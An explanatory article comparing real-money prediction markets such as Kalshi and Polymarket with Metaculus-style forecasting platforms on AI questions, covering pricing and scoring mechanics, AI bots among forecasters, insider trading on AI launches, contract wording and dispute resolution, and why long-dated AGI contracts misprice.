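# Do real-money prediction markets forecast AI better than Metaculus-style platforms?

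## How each platform turns opinions into a probability

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms are websites that gather many people's judgements about a future event and publish a probability for it. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, and the price is used as the probability. Kalshi and Polymarket run these markets with real money, and Manifold uses a play currency. On Metaculus and Good Judgment, forecasters state probabilities instead of trading, and they earn scores, standing and sometimes prizes for accuracy.

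These sites carry forecasts about AI, such as when a company will release its next model, which laboratory will top a leaderboard, and when artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can) will arrive. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the AGI date is among the site's most-cited questions. A journalist or official who looks up such a question may find several conflicting forecasts and have to decide which to trust. Few studies compare the platforms on identical AI questions, so much of the case for either kind of platform rests on its design.

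### Order books on Kalshi and Polymarket

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission licensed Kalshi in November 2020, and the exchange opened the next year. A Kalshi contract costs between 1 and 99 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. Kalshi pairs a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No rather than setting the price itself. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* describes how the two buyers together put up the $1. For example, one pays 70 cents for Yes, the other pays 30 cents for No, and the winner collects the $1.

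The order book is the list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces one from May 7, 2025, for a contract on whether US monthly inflation in April would exceed 0.3%. Yes cost 32 cents for the first $33.60, then 33 cents, with $3,336 on offer. No cost 72 cents. The two prices add up to $1.04 because of the spread, the gap between the 28 cents that someone was bidding for Yes and the 32 cents at which someone would sell it. A trader who accepts a standing offer is a "taker". A "maker" posts an offer and waits for a better price, at the risk that nobody accepts it.

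Kalshi and Polymarket use different rules to set the probability they display. Kalshi shows the price of the last trade, which was 28 cents for the inflation contract. Polymarket, where traders pay in cryptocurrency, shows the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, or the last trade if the spread is wider than 10 cents, according to Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook*. The inflation contract would have shown 30% under that rule. A new Polymarket contract has no price until a Yes order and a No order add up to a dollar, such as 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No.

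Neither exchange caps the size of a bet, but a large order uses up the cheap offers and moves the price against the bettor. The price moves less when there is more liquidity, meaning more on offer near the current price. Kalshi has recruited firms to supply liquidity through its *Initial Market Maker Program*, which began in March 2024 and required participants to quote prices in designated contracts during set hours. Most trades are small. In a sample of contracts with at least $1,000 of volume, running to April 2025, Bürgi and colleagues found a median trade of $35 and a median total stake of about $9,000 per contract.

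A market's price can differ from its traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues recount a result by the economist Charles Manski that if traders care only about expected profit and put all their money on the side they favour, a price *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 40 cents, that range is 16% to 64%. If traders instead maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the price equals the average belief. Prices also differ between markets. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) matched equivalent contracts across real-money venues and found typical gaps of 2–4% after trading costs, even among the most heavily traded contracts.

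### Manifold's automated market maker

An order book needs two people with opposite views, which a question with few traders may not have. Manifold solves this by using a formula to trade with anyone who wants to bet. As Manifold described the system in 2022, the fee for creating a question stocks a pool of Yes and No shares, and each unit of play money bet creates one new share of each kind. The bettor gets shares of the chosen side, and the pool keeps the rest.

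The most important part of the design is the rule for how many shares the bettor gets. *Designing Prediction Markets* derives the simplest version, in which the number of Yes shares in the pool multiplied by the number of No shares must stay constant. The probability equals the No shares divided by the total. Suppose a pool holds 100 Yes and 100 No shares, for a probability of 50%, and someone bets 50 on Yes. The bet adds 50 shares of each type to the pool, which then releases Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000, leaving about 67. The bettor gets 83 Yes shares at an average price of 0.60, and the probability rises to 69%. If the pool had held 1,000 of each, the same bet would have raised the probability only to 52%. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* gives a more general formula that lets the creator choose the starting probability. With a start of 50%, it reduces to this one.

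Manifold's currency, mana, does not convert to cash, and Manifold describes its traders as competing for prestige and a sense of progress. Anyone can open a market, and when Manifold launched, the market's creator also decided how it resolved. This allows AI questions that are too vague or too personal for an exchange to list.

### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

On Metaculus, a forecaster sets a probability with a slider and can revise it until the question closes. The site's main number, the Community Prediction, is a median of current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if the third person had said 1%. The site hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones, and it excludes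 bots from the calculation by default.

Metaculus used to compute a second aggregate that weighted forecasters by their track records. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted version had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction (lower is better). Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024.

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so the scoring rule has to give them a reason to report their true beliefs. Scoring them by the probability they gave to whatever happened would reward exaggeration. A worked table in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that under this rule, someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best average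 score by stating their true beliefs. It also heavily penalizes errors at the extremes. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong. Metaculus prefers this rule to the Brier score for that sensitivity, since it wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events.

Metaculus rescales the log score into a Baseline score and a Peer score. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with a coin flip, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question, and all the Peer scores on a question sum to zero. Both scores average over the whole time a question is open, so a forecast counts for as long as it stands, and waiting until the answer is obvious earns little. In tournaments, each person's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores,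 and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" provided the tournament has enough independent questions.

### How Good Judgment picks its forecasters

Good Judgment focuses on selecting forecasters. It grew out of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the 2010s. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes them as 83% male and 74% American, with an average age of forty. Each year the team named the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them in groups that worked together the following year.

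According to AI Impacts, the project also gave more weight to people with better records instead of taking a plain median, then "extremized" the result by moving it closer to 0 or 1. The reasoning is that forecasters who each hold a different piece of the evidence will each be too cautious, so if their average is 70%, the final forecast should perhaps be higher. The right size of this adjustment depends on how varied the group is, and researchers still dispute whether to make it at all. The company that followed the project sells superforecasters' work to clients and runs a public site, Good Judgment Open.

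### The same belief under both systems

Suppose a contract on whether a laboratory will release a model by June costs 40 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 60%. The trader values the contract at 60 cents and so expects to gain 20 cents. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers a fee of $0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) at price *P*, which would have reduced that gain by just under 2 cents.

A forecaster with the same 60% belief gets the best expected Brier score by reporting it. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this score as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Reporting 60% scores 0.16 if the release happens and 0.36 if it does not, an expected 0.24. Reporting 40% to match the market raises the expected score to 0.28. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The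 forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. Metaculus's Baseline score, where higher is better, also favors reporting the true belief, with an expected +2.9 for 60% and −8.8 for 40%.

The Brier score also reflects calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test because a forecaster can pass it by always quoting the long-run average, which doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

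Both systems reward honesty, but they weight confidence very differently. The trader chooses how many shares to buy. One who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth would put a third of it into this trade, which is $100 for someone with $300 and $1 million for someone with $3 million. The second person moves the price much further, though both have the same opinion. A well-informed minority, including insiders, can therefore move a market, but so can a rich and mistaken one. On Metaculus, a forecast of 95% shifts a median of 60% no further than a forecast of 65% does.

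Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* points out that traders in both play-money and real-money markets profit only by being more right than whoever took the other side. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, the average return across Kalshi contracts was about minus 20%. That average counts every contract equally, so it reflects heavy losses on cheap long shots. Metaculus forecasters risk only their reputation. They can win medals, leaderboard places and tournament cash, though Metaculus lists wanting to be right and to contribute to a public resource among their main motives.

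| Platform | Stake | Who writes questions | Who decides outcomes | Typical AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | US dollars | Kalshi; users can suggest | Kalshi, under each contract's rules | Leaderboard positions, AGI announcements |
| Polymarket | Cryptocurrency | Polymarket; users can suggest | Usually UMA, a blockchain service whose token holders vote on disputes | Model release dates, leaderboard positions |
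| Manifold | Play money | Any user | The question's creator | Almost anything, including AGI |
| Metaculus | None | Staff, and users subject to review | Metaculus administrators | AGI dates, AI legislation |
| Good Judgment | None | Staff and clients | Good Judgment staff | Commissioned forecasts, such as risks from a new model |

### AI systems among the forecasters

AI forecasters now work on both prediction markets and Metaculus-style platforms. Until recently, it was fair to think of these as separate human crowds, with bettors on the markets and hobbyists and selected experts on the Metaculus-style platforms. Metaculus runs a contest for AI forecasters called FutureEval, with $175,000 in prizes a year (Metaculus, *FutureEval*). It also has the best bots compete against a hand-picked team of professional forecasters.

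*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. The *p*-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That does not prove the teams were equally good, but the bots had improved quickly, having trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Because these points are 100 times a difference in log score, the bots of mid-2025 gave roughly 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened, and the bots of summer 2026 about a quarter of one percent less. Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, scoring 12.08 points below the professionals.

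In August, AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

Some AI systems forecast on both kinds of platform. Preseen's bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, and in July the company's founder told the blogger Scott Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems were entering the market.

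Comparing Kalshi with Metaculus in late 2026 therefore partly means comparing two ways of paying similar AI systems and pooling their forecasts. Metaculus excludes declared bots from the Community Prediction by default, while an order book has no such filter. But de Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. Agreement between a market price and a Metaculus median is weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups that worked separately.

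Copying may also make Metaculus forecasts less independent of market prices. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, Good Judgment objected that nobody had established whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or restating market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's earlier finding that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. A forecaster who consults a system like that may unknowingly bring the market's opinion to Metaculus.

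## The argument for real money, and its problems with insiders and contract wording

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has argued for nearly forty years that betting markets usually produce good forecasts, because people can make money in them by finding out the truth.

### Why profit should produce good forecasts

A trader who knows something that the price does not yet reflect can profit by trading on it, which moves the price toward the truth. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, adds that profit affects who takes part. People who realize they know less than the average trader tend to stay away, and people who don't realize it lose money and leave. A market therefore doesn't need someone to pick the experts in advance, which Good Judgment does. A Metaculus median doesn't filter forecasters this way, so a badly informed forecaster who keeps forecasting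 counts as much as a well-informed one.

Hanson wrote in 2007 that speculative markets had been at least as accurate as rival forecasts in every known field comparison. For example, orange juice futures improved on the National Weather Service's forecasts, and corporate sales markets beat official company forecasts. But the rivals were experts, polls and official bodies, not crowds scored for accuracy as on Metaculus-style platforms. Hanson's list is also better evidence for trading in general than for using real money, because it includes play-money Oscar markets that beat newspaper columnists.

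People with a stake in a forecast might pay to distort it. For example, a laboratory's investors could buy contracts on its model topping a leaderboard to make it look like the favorite. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants the price close to a private target. If other traders expect the investors to push the price up by 5 cents, they will sell enough to cancel the increase on average. The investors may still move the price by pushing harder or more gently than expected, but this is as likely to lower it as to raise it. This unpredictability also gives informed traders more mistaken bets to profit from, which makes research more worthwhile. Greater uncertainty about a manipulator's target can therefore make prices more accurate on average.

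Prices that are accurate on average can still mislead someone who reads them on the wrong day. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson acknowledges that a particular purchase can move the price if others mistake it for informed trading, and that the theory offers no absolute guarantee. The theory also depends on other traders having enough money to bet against the manipulator.

The people who run the exchanges make bolder claims. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now", and Kalshi's, Tarek Mansour, calls prediction markets "quintessential truth machines". Both have a commercial interest in saying so because their companies need bettors. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus quotes both claims in the magazine Asterisk (2026) and responds that the operators have not shown their markets to be more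 accurate than earlier forecasting methods. This writer also has a commercial interest, as the head of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting.

Another problem with Hanson's argument is that informed traders profit from uninformed ones, so if the uninformed all lose money and leave, the reward for research disappears. Stock markets avoid this because many people buy shares to save or to reduce a risk. Hanson notes that prediction markets have few such traders. These markets rely instead on people who bet for fun, to make a point or to earn bragging rights, and such people may not bet on every question that matters.

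### How much money AI questions attract

Most trading on Kalshi and Polymarket is on subjects other than AI. According to Asterisk, sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. The article reports about $25 million traded on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. Bettors put nearly ten times as much, $238 million, into whether Judy Shelton would become the nominee for chair of the Federal Reserve.

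According to the article, the AI markets are too poor to help anyone choosing a model provider or writing a regulation. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts cover too short a period to inform a decision, and Kalshi settles them using Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes instead of by performance on set tasks. These complaints are about the questions more than the prices, since a market could forecast next week's Arena leader perfectly and still be useless to a regulator.

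Hanson answers the complaint about volume by arguing that a prediction market needs only enough trading to attract a few people who have relevant information. By that standard, an AI contract must offer a prize large enough to pay for research, and whether it does depends heavily on the contract's date. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket contracts, recorded $5 million of volume and 7,380 traders on which company would have the best model at the end of June 2026. For the end of December 2026, a Struct snapshot showed $10,000 of volume and 89 traders. Some of that gap may close as the date approaches, but a forecast is most useful early. At the time of the snapshot, someone who had spent weeks studying the laboratories' plans for the year could have won very little by betting on the result.

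Thin trading also makes the displayed probability less precise. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 of volume across all its valuation ranges. The most popular range, $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion, displayed a probability of about 65.5%. Buying Yes cost 68.3 cents and buying No cost 37.3 cents, a spread of 5.6 cents. A trader who believed the true chance was 63% or 68% could not expect to profit from either bet, so had no incentive to move the price to that figure. This question is about a company's value rather than what its models can do, but the same arithmetic applies to any contract.

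### Insiders and AI launches

The people who know most about an AI release date work at the company that sets it. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who, an executive told staff, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or give details of the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reprints much of the report.

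The same report describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain under pseudonyms, so outsiders can see what each account, or wallet, has bet. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on signs such as the wallet's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The events included the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a new wallet bet on his return, made over $16,000 and never bet again.

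The Information found a similar pattern in December 2025. Over about a week, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them.

These patterns are suggestive, but they don't prove insider trading. One person can open 13 wallets, and a rumor can lead strangers to make the same bet. A stronger test would also count how often clusters of new wallets bet heavily on a launch that doesn't happen. No published detail connects the dismissed employee to any of the flagged wallets. In a separate case, a Google employee has faced charges since May 2026 over bets on search rankings, not AI models.

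Hanson would welcome the bettors if they were insiders. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg (2026) in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, because markets exist to inform decisions and insiders make prices more accurate. Coplan once held a similar view, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

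The objection is that insiders drive others away. Hanson describes this problem in stock markets, where ordinary people who trade against better-informed ones lose on average and so become less willing to trade. For example, suppose a market maker on an order book thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory will release a model by Friday. One order in five comes from an employee who knows the answer, and the rest are equally likely to buy Yes or sell it. The next order then has a 60% chance of being a buy if the release is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. A buy order should therefore raise the maker's estimate to 39%, and a sell order should lower it to 22%. To break even, the maker has to sell Yes at 39 cents and buy it at 22. Without the employee, both prices could be 30 cents.

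The same numbers support Hanson's side. Three buy orders in a row would raise the market maker's estimate from 30% to 59%, so the employee's knowledge reaches the public. But the 17-cent spread makes trading expensive for everyone else, including an outsider who has done honest research. Prices are therefore more informative just before a launch, but perhaps less accurate in the months before it.

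The signal also comes late. The browser bets gave at most 40 hours' notice and the GPT-5.2 bets about a week, and a reader would have had to notice the price moving and guess that it meant something. That could help a rival laboratory schedule an announcement or a journalist prepare a story, but it would do little for a school or a government department planning for what AI will be able to do next year. Asterisk distinguishes revealing private information from producing new information. Someone at OpenAI already knew the browser's launch date, and the public was about to learn it. Nobody knows the date of AGI, so insiders can't improve that forecast in the same way.

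In a 2007 paper, Hanson proposed a compromise for stock markets that would also suit prediction markets. Well-informed traders would have to announce their trades with ordinary traders in advance, perhaps by an hour. Other traders could then adjust their offers before the insider took them. This would protect the market maker in the example above, but it would not protect OpenAI's secret.

### What the rules forbid

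Regulators and exchanges have moved away from Hanson's position. By April 2026, according to Roytburg, both Kalshi and Polymarket had barred people from trading on contracts tied to their employers. Hanson thinks companies may reasonably use legal agreements to keep their secrets, but he objects to requiring everyone else to help. He argues that journalists also publish what organizations want to hide, and that the law should treat traders no more harshly than journalists.

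US law does not ban all trading on private information. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains the test in an advisory that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued on February 25, 2026. A trader may break the law by betting on an outcome he or she can influence, or by using confidential information in breach of a duty of trust, such as one owed to an employer. According to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*, the agency's enforcement director gave the example that a farmer may trade on what he sees of his own harvest. By that reasoning, an OpenAI engineer who bets on a secret launch date risks breaking the law, but a hobbyist who bets after spotting an unreleased model's name on a public web page probably doesn't.

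Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026) describes the two Kalshi cases behind the advisory. An editor for a YouTube channel who bet on its videos had to give up $5,397.58 in profit, pay another $15,000 and stay off the exchange for two years. A political candidate who bet on his own race paid $2,246.36 and was suspended for five years. Mondaq reports that in April the CFTC brought its first insider-trading charges over event contracts. The defendant, a US soldier accused of using classified plans to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also faces criminal charges. According to Roytburg, prosecutors allege that he turned $33,000 into roughly $400,000 on Polymarket.

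The law is still unsettled. The CFTC relies on a 2011 rule modeled on one for securities, but *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (de Silva, 2026) disputes that the rule is adequate. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (Cornerstone Research, 2026) describes a separate CFTC proposal to define the limits of event contracts more clearly. Detection should become easier because a final rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Mansour now presents detection as a strength of the markets, arguing that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

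To the extent that enforcement against insider trading works, prices before a launch will contain less inside knowledge, which weakens the case for their accuracy. But outsiders should find it safer to trade.

### How wording decides who gets paid

Even a perfectly informed trader is betting on a contract's exact terms. Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model pay according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. A better model that launches that afternoon doesn't count, and neither does one that Arena hasn't ranked.

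Arena can calculate its ranking with or without "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer better. Polymarket has listed contracts on both versions. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* gives the rules of the October 2025 contract, which used scores with style control off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the rules of a contract with it on. Two contracts for the same month can therefore correctly pay out on different companies. In June 2026, the style-controlled contract drew $1 million and 1,747 traders, by Struct's count, against $5 million for the unadjusted one.

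Both 2025 contracts broke ties by alphabetical order. If Google and xAI had tied for the top score, holders of Google contracts would have collected the full dollar and holders of xAI contracts nothing. By June 2026 Polymarket had changed the rule to compare models first by Arena rank, which they can share, then by unrounded score, and alphabetically only if those tie as well. This makes an alphabetical win very unlikely, but it also means that the 2025 and 2026 prices reflect opinion on slightly different questions about which AI is "best".

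The list of possible answers also affects how prices should be read. In one Kalshi market, traders bet on which company's model will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions, on December 31, 2026. According to the Taiwanese report *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026), every contract pays zero if a company outside Kalshi's list of nine wins. This was a real possibility in August, when a model from Abacus.AI, an unlisted company, stood fifth, less than four points behind the leader. The nine prices should therefore add up to less than a dollar, and a reader who scales them up to 100% will overstate every listed company's chances.

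The same report compares the market with a panel of eight "experts", but doesn't make clear whether they are people or AI systems. Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while the panel's medians were 35.0% for Anthropic, 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for an unlisted company. The wording can't explain a gap that large, since both forecasts were for the same table on the same date. The result at the end of December will fit one forecast better than the other, but a single outcome can't show which was better calibrated.

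### Who settles a dispute

On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and anyone who disagrees can challenge it. After a second challenge, holders of tokens from the blockchain service UMA vote on the outcome. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens each voter holds, so a few large holders can decide the result. According to The Defiant's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. The investigation also found that at least 60% of active voters had links to live Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract.

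Rules can also change during trading. In DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, a trader complains that Polymarket changed the terms of a contract after bettors had traded millions of dollars on it.

Kalshi decides outcomes itself, which avoids a vote by interested token holders but makes the company the judge of its own wording. The two methods can produce different outcomes from the same facts. Both exchanges had contracts on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket's contract resolved to Yes, while Kalshi read its own terms more narrowly, according to the law firm Steptoe. An AI contract on whether a company has "released" a model or "announced" AGI could be disputed in the same way.

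A price therefore estimates the chance that the judge will rule Yes, which may differ from the chance that the event happens. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the judge has a 10% chance of ruling wrongly whether or not it happens. A contract that pays $1 for Yes is then worth 74 cents, because the judge has a 72% chance of ruling Yes correctly and a 2% chance of ruling Yes by mistake.

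Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold face the same problem with less at stake. Metaculus administrators follow the question's resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes. If the wording proves unworkable, they can annul the question, which leaves everyone's score unchanged. Manifold relies on the question's creator to decide the outcome, which works well when the answer needs judgement, such as whether an AI's novel is any good. Traders have to trust the creator, who may also have bet, but moderators can step in. Both sides of a Polymarket bet have a much stronger reason to fight over the wording, because a bad ruling there can cost half a million dollars rather than points or play money.

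## The argument for forecasting without money, and the problem of AGI dates

In 2023 Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued that Metaculus belongs with science, which exists to understand the world, rather than with markets, which exist to set prices. She wrote that traders win only what others lose, and that large enough prizes give them a reason to manipulate an outcome instead of predicting it.

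### What people can do without a stake

A trader needs money to influence a prediction market, but anyone can sign up to Metaculus and enter a probability. A student with no savings who has followed AI chips for years counts as much there as a hedge fund.

People can also contribute to a Metaculus forecast when they agree with the current figure. Deger Turan, a later chief executive, made this point in 2024 on *Scaling Superforecasting*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If a contract costs 60 cents and a trader also puts the chance at 60%, the trader has nothing to gain by buying or selling, so the order book doesn't record that opinion. On Metaculus the same person can enter 60%. The median stays the same, but the next few outliers will move it less.

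Forecasters with no money at stake also have less reason to withhold evidence. The blog Entropic Thoughts, whose author expected to dislike Metaculus but came to like it, objects that markets are adversarial. A trader who explains a bet too early helps someone else take the profit. Turan recalled an official in Taiwan who could not use a forecast that had jumped from 30% to 40% because nobody had posted a reason. Metaculus encourages forecasters to comment and pays its professionals to write up their reasoning. The contrast with markets is weaker in tournaments, where everyone competes for one prize pool and sharing a good argument helps rivals.

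Exchanges earn fees from trading, so they have an incentive to offer questions that many people want to bet on. Metaculus moderators choose among users' proposals and give priority to six areas, including AI. The site also asks conditional questions. For example, forecasters might estimate the chance of a serious AI accident twice, once assuming that a safety law passes and once assuming that it fails. Metaculus then annuls the question whose assumption proves false. Alexander notes that exchanges have been slow to offer such questions, partly because they would have to refund bets whose condition was not met.

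For AGI, the most useful difference is that Metaculus forecasters answer a date question by drawing a curve that spreads probability over all the possible dates, and the site combines these curves into one. An exchange has to sell a separate contract for each deadline, so a reader must subtract one price from another to get the chance for a single year. If "before 2029" trades at 30 cents and "before 2030" at 38 cents, the implied chance of AGI arriving in 2029 is 8%. But if each price could be 2 cents too high or too low, that chance could be anywhere from 4% to 12%. Curves can also be falsely precise. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, told Turan that drawing one meant being very specific about an uncertainty that did not feel specific.

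On Manifold, people trade without real money, and anyone can create a market. *Manifold Markets* argues that nobody will discover the best use of prediction markets until people can create their own and experiment. Polymarket once took suggestions through a chat server, but only for questions of general interest. The essay compares this to having to email Twitter's founder for permission to tweet. Five people at a start-up can use Manifold to bet on whether their own model will be ready by March, a question of no interest to an exchange's customers.

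### Weak rewards and old forecasts

Advocates of betting reply that a site that asks everyone for an opinion will get many careless ones. In 2021 *Mantic Monday* reported complaints from the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo about the points system that Metaculus then used. On many questions, even a completely wrong forecast gained points. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would therefore outscore someone who spent an hour on one. Forecasting that carelessly on a real market would lose money. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, answered that the site wanted people to make many forecasts. Someone lazily collecting points would do best by copying the existing forecast, which would leave it unchanged.

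The Peer score no longer guarantees points to everyone, but it still rewards copying. Turan said in 2024 that someone who copied the Community Prediction would do "pretty well in a tournament". A person who spends a week on an AI question and finds that the crowd is badly wrong earns one good score, whereas a trader might earn thousands of dollars. That person also can't buy extra weight for their forecast. On Metaculus's main AGI question, a specialist has one forecast among about 1,900 and can move the median further only by persuading other people.

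Another complaint is that a Metaculus forecast can stand long after its author loses interest, though it counts for less as it ages. But *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets*, an analysis of questions that appeared on both sites, found that Metaculus tended to update faster. A commenter attributed this to the larger number of people revising their forecasts on Metaculus. Manifold uses play money, though, so the result doesn't show that Metaculus keeps up with Kalshi, where anyone who spots an out-of-date price can make real money from it.

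### The cost of waiting for AGI

Hanson's argument for markets assumes that someone who can tell a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. A contract on AGI may take so long to pay out that correcting its price is no longer profitable.

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and a trader who believes the chance is 50% could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested at 5% grows to $1.63 in ten years, so a 50% chance of receiving $1 then is worth about 31 cents today. The trader will therefore pay at most 31 cents for either Yes or No. A No contract costs $1 minus the price of Yes, so the trader has no reason to buy either one while Yes is priced between 31 and 69 cents.

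A trader with belief *p* who could earn interest *r* for *T* years stays out when the price is between *p*/(1 + *r*)^*T* and 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*. The width of that gap doesn't depend on *p*. At 5% interest, it is 39 cents for a ten-year contract and just under 5 cents for a one-year contract. For unlikely events, nearly all of the gap lies above the trader's belief. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance within ten years would not bet against it until a Yes contract cost about 45 cents, so contracts on unlikely events can stay overpriced for years.

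Traders can sell before a contract resolves. *Mantic Monday* gives the example of someone who buys a century-long climate contract at 50 cents and sells it at 80 cents ten years later, after temperatures have risen as expected. This works if evidence arrives gradually, as it does to some extent with AI, where each new model changes people's estimates. But the next buyer will pay less for the contract because of the years that remain until it resolves.

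Exchanges can narrow the gap by paying interest on stakes. If an exchange invested the dollar behind each contract at 4% and gave the winner the proceeds, the trader in the first example would pay up to 45 cents for either side and would stay out only when the price was between 45 and 55 cents. At 5% the gap would disappear. Kalshi began paying variable interest on open positions in 2024, at about 4%. In 2025 Polymarket began paying a 4% annual reward, also variable, on some long-dated contracts. A trader with a ten-year horizon still has to guess future rates.

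A bolder proposal, in *forecasting newsletter looking back at 2021*, is to hold traders' stakes in the S&P 500 share index, so that traders as a group would gain as the stock market grew. *Mantic Monday* doubts that this would be enough over very long periods. An index fund growing at 5% a year multiplies money by 131 in a century, and correcting a 5% mispricing as well raises that to 138. Anyone skilled enough to correct the mispricing could do better elsewhere, since finding shares that grew at 6% a year would multiply their money by 339.

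### When the winner can't use the money

AGI might also change what money is worth. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but thinks that in a fifth of the cases where it arrives, money would be worthless, because of a catastrophe or because nobody needs to buy anything. The trader can ignore those cases, which make up 10% of possible futures, because cash kept out of the market would be worthless in them too. Yes wins in 40% of possible futures and No in the other 50%, so the trader will treat 40/90 of a dollar, or about 44 cents, as the fair price of a Yes contract that pays $1.

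If *d* is the share of AGI outcomes in which money is worthless, the price tends toward *p*(1 − *d*)/(*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*), ignoring the cost of waiting. For a contract on human extinction, *d* is 1 and the price is zero. Even someone certain of extinction would pay nothing for Yes, because nobody would be left to collect.

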